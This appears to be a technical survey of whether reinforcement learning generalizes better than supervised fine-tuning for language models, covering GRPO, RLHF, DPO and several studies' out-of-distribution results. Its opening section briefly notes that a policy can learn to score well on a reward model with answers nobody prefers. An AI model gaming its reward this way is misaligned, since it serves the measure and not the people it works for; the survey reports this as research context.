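# Whether reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning outside the training distribution

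## How the two methods train a model, and what "generalizes better" can mean

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are the two main ways of adapting a language model after its initial training. In SFT, the model learns to imitate example answers. In RL, it writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Several research groups have reported that RL-trained models cope better with inputs unlike their training data, a view that Chu and colleagues summarized in 2025 as "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". Other groups find that the difference shrinks or disappears when SFT uses better examples. Whether RL generalizes better matters in practice because developers use both methods to teach models how to behave and cannot train them on every situation they will encounter. The question is hard to answer because researchers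 use "generalizes better" to describe at least four different findings.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a base model that, when given the question "What is the capital of France?", continues with the same question about Germany and Italy. Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it often alternates between SFT and RL. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model from 2025, with SFT, then RL, then SFT and RL again.

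### Imitating answers and rewarding them

Both methods adjust a model's parameters $\theta$, which determine the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ that the model gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. Researchers call $\pi_\theta$ the policy. An answer is a string of tokens, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

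SFT needs a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ with reference answers $y^*$, and it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs from the dataset. The quantity inside the brackets, the negative log-likelihood, is zero when the model is certain of the reference answer and grows without limit as the model's probability for that answer approaches zero. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. This is the pretraining loss with different data, except that trainers usually count only the tokens of the answer, so that the model does not learn to write the user's questions. The loss depends only on the probability of $y^*$, so giving high probability to a correct solution in different words does not reduce it.

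RL maximizes the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is a number that grades the answer $y$, which now comes from the policy itself. Training samples an answer and then changes its log-probability in proportion to the reward. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two gradients and show that SFT is formally a special case of RL. The reward is $1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$ for an exact copy of the reference answer $y^*$ and zero for every other answer. If the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.001, sampling would produce it about once in a thousand tries, and the reward would then be 1,000. SFT therefore pushes the model hardest towards the answers to which it assigns the lowest probability. RL does not, because an answer that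 the model never samples cannot affect its training.

The algorithm that researchers most often use for RL on checkable problems is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The result, $\hat{A}_i$, is the advantage of answer $i$. If two of eight answers are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, the average is 0.25, and each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO also limits each step. Once a good answer is more likely under the new policy than under the policy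 that sampled it by a set margin (say 20%), making it even more likely doesn't improve the objective. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO builds on, uses the same limit but takes its baseline from an additional network that learns to predict the reward.

The source of the reward depends on the task. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, then grades answers during RL. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the standard recipe, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the RL stage. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program grades the answers, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against tests. A reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy can learn to score well with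 answers that nobody would prefer. Lambert considers RLVR less prone to this problem.

RL can only reinforce what the model already produces at least occasionally. Developers therefore usually run SFT first, which teaches the question-and-answer format and lifts the success rate above zero. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, note that RL without SFT first often stalls on harder tasks. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, instead applied GRPO directly to a base model. But in many published comparisons the "RL model" has had both kinds of training, so the contrast is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

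Some methods fall between SFT and RL. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) samples answers from the model, keeps the ones that a checker marks correct, and runs ordinary SFT on them. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model and, in its basic form, no sampling. Its loss falls as the policy shifts probability towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one, relative to the model it started from. DPO has the objective of RLHF but uses fixed data, as SFT does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) left open how well such a policy generalizes out of distribution compared with one that learns from an explicit reward.

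### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Many explanations of RL's behavior turn on how far training moves a model from where it began. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)$ is zero when $P$ and $Q$ are identical. It is not symmetric, because the sum weights each answer by its probability under $P$ alone. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, and the target $P$ gives each a probability of 0.5, while the model $Q$ gives one 0.99 and the other 0.01. Then $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)$, the forward KL, is about 1.61, and $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|P)$, the reverse KL, is about 0.64. If the model drops the rarer answer, the forward KL becomes infinite, but the reverse KL rises only to 0.69. Forward KL therefore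 heavily penalizes a model for missing answers that the target gives, while reverse KL penalizes this only lightly but heavily penalizes answers that the target never gives.

Lambert works through the algebra that connects the two directions with the two training methods. The SFT loss equals the forward KL from the data to the policy, up to a constant. For RL the connection requires a penalty on distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model at the start of RL:

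$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model. The optimal policy under this objective is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which is the reference model with its high-reward answers scaled up. Maximizing the objective is equivalent to minimizing the reverse KL to that policy. Some researchers think RL forgets less than SFT because it minimizes reverse KL rather than forward KL. But the derivation requires a positive $\beta$, and many recent RLVR runs, including Chaudhry's, set it to zero.

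### Four findings under one phrase

Test inputs are in distribution (ID) when they come from the same source as the training inputs and out of distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. "Training" here means fine-tuning, so programming problems are OOD for a model fine-tuned on mathematics, even though its pretraining data included plenty of code.

Suppose model A scores 80 on ID inputs and 60 on OOD inputs, while model B scores 50 and 45. A has the higher absolute OOD score, so it is the better choice for unfamiliar inputs. B has the smaller generalization gap (the ID score minus the OOD score), at 5 points compared with A's 20. The gap indicates how much a familiar benchmark overstates performance elsewhere. But it can mislead when used to rank training methods, because a model that training didn't improve can still have a gap of zero.

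Researchers may also use "generalizes better" to mean that a larger share of the improvement on the trained task carries over to other tasks. Measuring this requires the scores from before training. If A and B both started from a model that scored 40 on each test, A gained 40 points ID and 20 OOD, while B gained 10 and 5. Half of the improvement carried over in both cases, so A and B tie by this measure, although A gained four times as much on the OOD test.

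Retention means that a model keeps earlier abilities that the new training did not practice. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that many comparisons of SFT with RL measure retention and provide little evidence about whether the model learned anything that transfers. They fine-tuned the base model InternLM2.5-20B by SFT on worked mathematics solutions, and its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 53.7% to 80.3%. Its score on graduate-level science questions also rose, from 20.9% to 41.4%, which is transfer. But the same training lowered its score on a test of following explicit instructions from 51.1% to 46.9%, which is a loss of retention.

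Published scores show the same ambiguity as those of the invented models A and B. Liu and colleagues trained robot-control policies by both methods in 2025. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose reproduction came close to their RL results, reports that the RL policies succeeded in about 94% of attempts in familiar scenes and 75% in unfamiliar ones, while the SFT policies succeeded in 78% and 55%. RL led by 20 points in unfamiliar scenes and by 16 in familiar ones, so most of its OOD advantage here accompanies better performance on the task in general.

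In Chaudhry's experiment, the task is to take a range of whole numbers, apply a series of filters and transformations, and report a result such as a count or a median. The OOD problems have wider ranges and more steps. On the prompt set of mixed difficulty, GRPO generalizes better if measured by OOD score, which is higher, but worse if measured by the gap, which is wider.

| Comparison | Model | ID score | OOD score | Gap |
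|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | A | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Invented example | B | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Robot control | RL | 94 | 75 | 19 |
| Robot control | SFT | 78 | 55 | 23 |
| Counting task | GRPO | 78.8 | 30.8 | 48.0 |
| Counting task | RFT | 69.6 | 27.3 | 42.3 |

The counting figures only illustrate the arithmetic. Chaudhry draws no OOD conclusion from them because 47.5% of GRPO's OOD answers hit the length limit and counted as wrong, compared with 12.2% of RFT's. The untrained base model scored 67.3 and 25.0, the same gap as RFT's.

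### What changes between training and test

Calling a test out-of-distribution (OOD) doesn't specify how it differs from the training data. The mildest difference is a new topic within a familiar kind of task. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) cites several studies of this kind in which RL outperformed SFT on document classes absent from training, on medical multiple-choice questions (by 8 points), and on translation into untrained languages. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) cites work in which training on one branch of mathematics, such as geometry, helped with another, such as algebra.

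Some tests keep the problem the same but change the instructions for reading or answering it. Lin and colleagues trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested them with prompts that renamed the commands 1, 2, 3 and 4. A model can fail the renamed version without having become any worse at pushing boxes.

Harder instances keep the instructions the same but demand more of the model. The same researchers trained on a 6 × 6 grid with one box and tested on a 10 × 10 grid with two. Some experiments mix the two kinds of change. In a card game that Chu and colleagues used, players combine card values to reach 24. The jack, queen and king each count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. This new rule also introduces card values larger than any in training, so either change could cause a wrong answer.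 Lin and colleagues classify it as a mixed shift and add versions that avoid the larger values by counting all three cards as 5 or as 7.

A new domain is a larger shift. Ren and colleagues trained on mathematics alone and tested on programming, science and general knowledge, where little except habits of reasoning could carry over. A new environment changes the surroundings a model acts in, such as the unfamiliar scenes in the robot experiments. A good result on one of these shifts is weak evidence of how a model will do on the others.

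### What a fair comparison holds equal

A fair comparison requires more than matching the starting model and the prompts, which are the easiest things to match. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes a careful setup of the usual kind, in which both methods used the same two base models and the same 47,000 mathematics problems. But SFT used complete chains of reasoning from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, while RL used only feedback on whether the model's own final answers were right. SFT therefore had far more information per problem. If the trained models then behave differently, the cause may be the objective or the origin of the answers.

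Chaudhry's design removes that difference by comparing GRPO with RFT. Both methods learn from answers generated by the model being trained, and both use the same checker. On the easy and mixed-difficulty prompt sets, each method also had a sampling budget of 19,200 answers. RFT used the best of nine hyperparameter settings for each prompt set, while GRPO used one recipe with no search. GRPO still led on in-distribution problems, by 8.4 points with easy prompts and 9.2 with mixed ones. For one small model and one synthetic task, this is good evidence that something beyond the choice of prompts separates the methods.

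The two methods still trained on different numbers of correct answers. RFT sampled all its answers from the untrained model, and on the mixed prompts it kept 7,961 correct ones, only 595 of them to hard problems. GRPO samples new answers throughout training, so as the model improves, more of its answers to hard problems are correct. GRPO also learns from the wrong answers. Most of its gain on this prompt set was on the hard problems.

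Even within one method, the same number of training steps can give different results. Ren and colleagues ran SFT twice for 640 update steps with the same batch size, once with eight passes over about 2,500 examples and once with one pass over about 20,000. The first run scored 59.9% on the graduate science questions and the second 46.8%. A study that matched SFT and RL on update steps could therefore make SFT look strong or weak depending on the schedule it chose. Prompt variety also matters. Lin and colleagues attribute much of SFT's reported failure on new instructions to training data that repeat one fixed wording.

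Test conditions can also skew the comparison. RL-trained models often write longer answers, so a tight length limit lowers their scores more, as it did in the counting task. Small differences are unreliable in any case, since Chaudhry found that evaluating the same trained model on another machine could change its in-distribution score by up to 2.3 points.

How much to equalize between the two methods depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer choosing a method on a fixed budget would match total cost and let the rest vary. A researcher asking whether the reward objective itself produces wider generalization would have to train SFT on the model's own answers and keep refreshing them as the model learns. Chaudhry partly did this on a smaller set of 73 prompts. GRPO led ordinary RFT by 10.9 points on in-distribution problems, and resampling the answers in three rounds, compared with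 GRPO's 300, recovered 3.2 of those points.

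## Models trained on human preferences, tested on unfamiliar prompts

Most early RLHF papers tested models on the same kind of prompt used in training. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test on unfamiliar prompts in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They concluded that RLHF generalizes better than SFT, particularly when test prompts differ more from the training prompts, but produces less diverse outputs. Their detailed results support a narrower claim about generalization.

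### The comparison on summaries and instructions

The experiments started from LLaMA 7B, Meta's 2023 base model, and covered two tasks. For summarization, the SFT model learned from about 120,000 Reddit posts with their summaries, and a reward model learned from about 64,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. PPO then trained the SFT model against that reward model, with a KL penalty. For instruction following, Kirk and colleagues used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project that had trained LLaMA 7B in much the same stages. AlpacaFarm's example answers came from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

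They also tested best-of-N sampling, which involves no RL. For each prompt, the SFT model generates N answers (here 16), the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

The summarization models were tested on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The instruction models were tested on two out-of-distribution sets, AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions. AlpacaEval combines prompts from several public datasets of instructions and dialogues. Sequential Instructions contains requests with several linked steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining why each belongs there. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer, and a model's score is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred its answer to the reference.

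| Shift | Order of OOD scores | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts to news articles | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm to AlpacaEval | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Similar for all three |
| AlpacaFarm to Sequential Instructions | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT | Much smaller for RLHF |

RLHF scored above SFT on every test set, familiar or not, so it was the better choice for unfamiliar prompts. But the gap between its scores on familiar and unfamiliar prompts was smaller than SFT's only on Sequential Instructions. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the methods' answers directly. RLHF's win rate against SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar prompts, which they took as a sign that RLHF generalizes better on AlpacaEval too. In their closing discussion, however, they call the results that control for performance on familiar prompts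 "mixed" and describe RLHF as similar to SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts.

RLHF's one clear advantage in the gap came on Sequential Instructions, where each prompt asks for several steps. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, reused the instruction test sets and measured how closely their prompts resemble the SFT training prompts. The average similarity was 0.15 for Sequential Instructions, 0.13 for the ID test set and 0.08 for AlpacaEval. By this measure, the multi-step prompts are no less familiar in content than the ID prompts, but they ask for more at once. RLHF's advantage on them is therefore evidence about harder instances of a familiar task, and only weak evidence about new subject matter.

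The results also depend on GPT-4 as a judge. On existing human comparisons of summaries, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, which Kirk and colleagues reasonably take as support for using it. They also had people rate the models' own summaries for 25 inputs from each test set. On the news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time, while the human raters preferred each model's summary 30% of the time. On the Reddit posts, the human raters preferred the RLHF model's summary 48% of the time and the SFT model's 40%, so by their ratings RLHF's performance fell more from Reddit to news. A sample of 25 is far too small to overturn the main result (GPT-4's 8% is two articles), but the human ratings don't confirm RLHF's lead on news, which therefore depends on GPT-4's judgment.

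For instruction following, a higher win rate also doesn't show whether a model's answers are more accurate or just longer or better styled. Janiak and colleagues note that AlpacaFarm's preference data favor longer answers and that its PPO model, the one in this comparison, strongly tends to write them.

Kirk and colleagues also ran experiments on OPT, an older family of Meta models, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained the models on one part of the Reddit data (for example, only the shorter posts) and tested them on the rest. At the largest size, best-of-N again did best, followed by RLHF and then SFT. RLHF's gap shrank as the models grew, more clearly than SFT's did. However, the scores came from another reward model, which may favor methods that optimized against a similar one.

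### What best-of-16 sampling isolates

RLHF adds a reward model trained on human preferences and uses RL to change the SFT model's parameters. Best-of-16 uses the same reward model but leaves the SFT model unchanged. It beat RLHF on summaries for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the reward model improved summaries at least as much without RL as with it. RLHF did better on instructions, and Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why. Best-of-16 also takes far more compute to run, since the model generates 16 answers for every one a user sees.

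The reward model for summaries held up well on news. Given two summaries, it picked the one people had preferred 75.8% of the time for Reddit posts and 71.6% for news articles, where guessing would score 50%. People also agree with each other less about news summaries (about 66%, compared with 70% for Reddit), so the drop in accuracy may reflect noisier labels rather than a worse reward model. Kirk and colleagues describe this as near-perfect generalization. They also point out that best-of-16 and SFT had the same generalization gap. They argue that if the reward model had also become worse on news, its losses would have compounded the SFT model's, so the SFT model's decline must account for all of best-of-16's drop.

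The equal gaps are weaker evidence than this suggests, because an unchanged reward model need not produce equal gaps. Suppose a perfect judge picks from 16 independent answers. If 10% of the SFT model's answers beat the reference, the chance that at least one of the 16 does is $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or 81%. If only 5% of its answers beat the reference, the chance is 56%. The SFT model drops 5 points and best-of-16 drops 25, so the gap between them changes even though the judge is still perfect. The accuracy figures are better evidence that the reward model coped with the news articles.

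Best-of-n sampling can only choose among the answers that the SFT model writes, however good the reward model is. In an extreme case from Janiak and colleagues, the reward model was trained on preference data that included harmful requests, while the SFT model had been trained on no safety examples. On an unfamiliar set of harmful requests, the SFT model gave a harmful answer 91% of the time. Best-of-16 reduced this only to 74%, but PPO with the same reward model reduced it to 2%. RL can make an initially rare answer common over many updates, whereas best-of-16 always samples from the same SFT model.

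### Why a reward model should help at all

Kirk and colleagues did not test an explanation for RLHF's better scores. They mention a suggestion by the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg that SFT can train a model to assert things that conflict with what it has learned, while RLHF does not force it to. A much simpler explanation is that the RLHF model benefited from 64,000 human comparisons that the SFT model was not trained on.

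*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) removed that difference by giving two methods the same comparisons. An offline method such as DPO trains the policy directly on the fixed comparisons. An online method first trains a reward model on them, then uses it to score new answers from the policy. It is puzzling that the online method does better, because the reward model's only information about human preferences comes from the same comparisons, and sampling more answers from the policy adds no human judgments of them.

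The puzzle has a precise form. Both methods usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference in reward:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 1 gives 0.73. An online method fits $r$ to the comparisons and then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty. As the previous section explained, that policy $\pi^*$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and subtracting one answer from the other gives

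$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The constant of proportionality cancels because both answers belong to the same prompt. DPO puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the policy to the comparisons in one step. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, chiefly that both optimizations succeed completely and that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions.

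In practice the two methods produce different policies. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4o to judge the summaries. Both methods used the DPO loss and the same hyperparameters. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new preference pair. The online version won by roughly 10 to 12 points, whether they used all the human comparisons or only a fraction. Online training also improved a policy that had already finished DPO, with no new human labels.

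### Explanations that the experiments count against

Other researchers had proposed several explanations for the online advantage. One is that the policy's own answers are more useful to learn from. Swamy and colleagues object that this leaves the mechanism unexplained, because the labels on those answers still come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. Another is that offline training lets the policy drift too far from the reference model. But both versions used the same penalty, and earlier work had found that adding the KL term missing from DPO did not fully close the gap. A third is that extra samples make the optimization easier, but nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely changed the win rate.

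Swamy and colleagues also tested whether reward models merely make better use of varied data. When all the comparisons came from a single SFT policy, online training still improved a policy already trained with DPO. But online training that started from the SFT model only roughly matched DPO. They don't claim to have ruled out any of these factors completely.

One proposal is that reward models generalize better than policies. To test it, Swamy and colleagues compared an ordinary reward model with scores computed from a policy's own probabilities, as in DPO. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on held-out human comparisons and the best at choosing among new summaries from the SFT and DPO policies, which differ from the summaries that people had compared. Reward models did generalize better in this sense, but they already had an advantage on familiar data, and that advantage still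 needed an explanation. "Out of distribution" also means something different here than in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, because the summaries were unfamiliar but the prompts were still Reddit posts.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, meaning that recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one. A simple rule takes fewer examples to learn. If the reward model learns a simple rule for judging summaries, RL only has to consider policies that are optimal under a rule of that kind, whereas DPO has to search all the policies the model can express, using the same limited data. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries almost as well as a reward model of the policy's size.

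If the explanation is right, the online advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. To test this, Swamy and colleagues first cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging. Online training improved the win rate over DPO by only about 1 point. They then restored normal summaries but replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words of a summary appear, in order, in a human-written reference summary. Judging by this metric effectively requires having the reference text, and a model that had it could write it out. Online training gave no improvement over DPO here, although an extra pass of DPO gave a small one, so the policy still had room to improve.

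Both results fit the explanation, but they could have other causes. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed set of comparisons covers a larger share of them, which would help offline training for reasons unrelated to judging. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have learned the metric badly, which would limit how much online training could gain from it.

A policy trained with DPO can serve as an implicit reward model, with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as its score. Such models are often less accurate than explicit ones, which put a separate output layer on the same network. One suggested reason is that an implicit reward model has to learn to write correct answers as well as recognize them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that it doesn't. A policy can score every correct answer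 above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its probability of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ equals $\beta$, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that almost never wrote a correct answer could learn to rank answers perfectly and still almost never write a correct one.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such a route is easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training on pairs of valid and invalid routes, the implicit reward model could not write a single valid route, even though it ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one.

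Razin and colleagues attribute the usual accuracy difference between explicit and implicit reward models to wording. Training an implicit reward model, which is a policy used as a reward model, raises the score of particular strings of tokens, but the score of a paraphrase may stay the same or fall. Explicit reward models depend more on the network's internal representation of an answer, which tends to be similar across paraphrases. In tests on six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which type generalized better depended on how the test data differed from the training data. The explicit type was more robust when answers were paraphrased or translated, while the implicit type did as well or better on mathematics and code after training on general preference data.

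This weakens one part of the argument by Swamy and colleagues, who attribute the lower accuracy of policy-based scores to the difficulty of learning to write. It does not refute their main claim, which is about the policies that training produces. If anything, the Hamiltonian experiment supports that claim by showing how a model can satisfy an offline preference loss almost perfectly without learning to produce good answers.

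### The explanation and the news articles

If judging summaries is simpler than writing them, performance at judging should also decline less when the subject changes. The figures from Kirk and colleagues are consistent with this. The reward model's accuracy fell by 4.2 points on news articles, about as much as human agreement did, while the win rates of all three methods dropped clearly. However, accuracy and win rates are not directly comparable, because accuracy measures how well the model chooses between two summaries, while a win rate also depends on how hard the reference summaries are to beat.

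A generation-verification gap can explain why training with a reward model gives a better policy overall, but it gives little reason to expect that policy to lose less performance on prompts outside its RL training. If the policy had inherited the reward model's robustness, RLHF should have lost less performance than SFT on the news articles, and it did not. A likely reason is that the reward model scored only summaries of Reddit posts during PPO, so its ability to score news summaries never influenced the policy's training. Best-of-16 does use the reward model on the news articles themselves, and it had the highest score there.

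### More methods and newer models

The RLHF model had preference data and the SFT model did not, so the natural control is an offline method trained on the same preferences. Janiak and colleagues compared PPO with three such methods on LLaMA 7B: DPO; KTO, which learns from single answers labeled desirable or undesirable; and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rated several qualities of the answers separately. The factuality score, which covers accuracy and completeness, is the percentage of answers rated at least as good as the reference.

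| Method | ID | AlpacaEval | Sequential Instructions | Gap on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 74.0 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 13.5 |
| Best-of-16 | 75.6 | 62.6 | 82.9 | 13.0 |
| PPO | 77.6 | 58.9 | 75.4 | 18.8 |
| DPO | 76.5 | 66.2 | 85.0 | 10.3 |
| KTO | 79.7 | 66.9 | 85.8 | 12.8 |
| ORPO | 77.6 | 62.1 | 81.1 | 15.5 |

PPO, the only online RL method in the table, has the widest gap and the lowest scores on both OOD sets. The offline methods, DPO and KTO, do best. Taken at face value, this contradicts the idea that RL itself helps on unfamiliar prompts.

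The PPO figures are uncertain, though. These scores are for a sampling temperature of 1.0. At 0.1, the paper's main results give PPO 58.9 on AlpacaEval and 74.5 on Sequential Instructions, but a separate table of error rates implies 65.7 and 84.2, which would put it well above SFT. The two tables agree on the other methods. The PPO model in the error-rate table is also much wordier, so it may be AlpacaFarm's original one. If so, the higher scores would match the earlier finding that this model beats SFT on multi-step instructions.

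On safety, PPO and DPO generalized best. Both gave harmful answers to about 2% of the unfamiliar harmful requests, compared with 34% for KTO and 46% for ORPO. All four methods learned from the same kind of safety data. Whether training was online or offline does not explain the difference, because DPO is offline and did about as well as PPO, which is online. SFT gave harmful answers 91% of the time, but the comparison is not fair because its training data contained no safety examples.

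PPO and DPO differ both in their loss and in where their answers come from. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two differences by running both DPO and GRPO on fresh answers. The two methods performed about equally well, even when the policy's answers were refreshed only occasionally, and both strongly outperformed offline training. This held for mathematics with checkable solutions and for open-ended instructions, which suggests that fresh answers matter more than the choice between these two losses. In mathematics, however, a checker's grades on new answers add new information, so the puzzle about reward models does not arise. The results also measure overall performance, so they do not show how much each method loses under a distribution shift.

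*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) repeated the test of transfer from Reddit posts to news articles with two newer base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. The table compares SFT alone with SFT followed by GRPO, both trained only on Reddit data. Scores are win rates against the reference summaries, as judged by GPT-5-nano.

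| Base model | Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | SFT | 43.1 | 39.0 | 4.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | SFT, then GRPO | 51.1 | 42.8 | 8.3 |

GRPO scored higher than SFT on news with both models, as RLHF did with LLaMA 7B. But GRPO greatly narrowed the gap for Llama and doubled it for OLMo. OLMo's small gap under SFT doesn't show that SFT generalized well, because the base model already scored 39.1 on news before fine-tuning, and SFT on Reddit posts did not raise that score.

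The choice of data mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Adding news summaries to Llama's SFT data raised its score on news from 36.1 to 57.3, almost level with GRPO trained on Reddit alone. Karouzos and colleagues also had a larger model write new summaries of the news articles. SFT on these reached 83.4, and GRPO with preference pairs built from them reached 80.2, so RL lost its advantage on news once SFT had suitable examples. Both scores may be inflated, because the preference pairs ranked the larger model's summary above the human one and the judge was also a language model.

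The finding from the 2023 models most likely to apply to others is that preference-based RL usually scores higher than SFT on unfamiliar prompts when both train on the same narrow source. Whether RL's scores also drop less than SFT's on those prompts has varied with the test set and the base model. Theory does not settle the question. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove that a policy's shortfall from the best possible one shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training prompts, but only for a simplified reward and for new prompts from the same source. The experimental results also may not hold for today's leading models. The experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, each trained on one or two kinds of data, while leading models are much larger and go through RL on many tasks, so a news article would hardly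 be new to them.

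## Changed rules in a familiar task: the claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a familiar task with one rule changed, whereas the move from Reddit posts to news articles changed only the subject matter. The prompt stated the new rule explicitly. Under that rule, RL raised the model's score somewhat, while further SFT lowered it sharply. Later experiments reproduced the SFT failure but largely removed it by changing the SFT data.

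### The card game and the navigation task

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. GeneralPoints is the card game described earlier, in which the jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The model must use each of its four cards once, and every test hand includes a face card. V-IRL is a navigation task on real city streets, where the model follows written directions one action at a time. In training it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "north" or "southwest", but in the test it may only use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Each task has a text version and a version with images of the cards or streets.

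Chu and colleagues trained one copy of an SFT checkpoint further with SFT and another with PPO, and compared them at equal computation. During RL, a verifier graded each answer and returned a short message, for instance that the formula was incorrect. The model then tried again with its earlier attempts and the verifier's messages in the prompt, up to five times per hand in the card game. A hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The SFT data contained only expert answers, with no mistakes or revisions.

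| Task | Change at test | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | New card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | New card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
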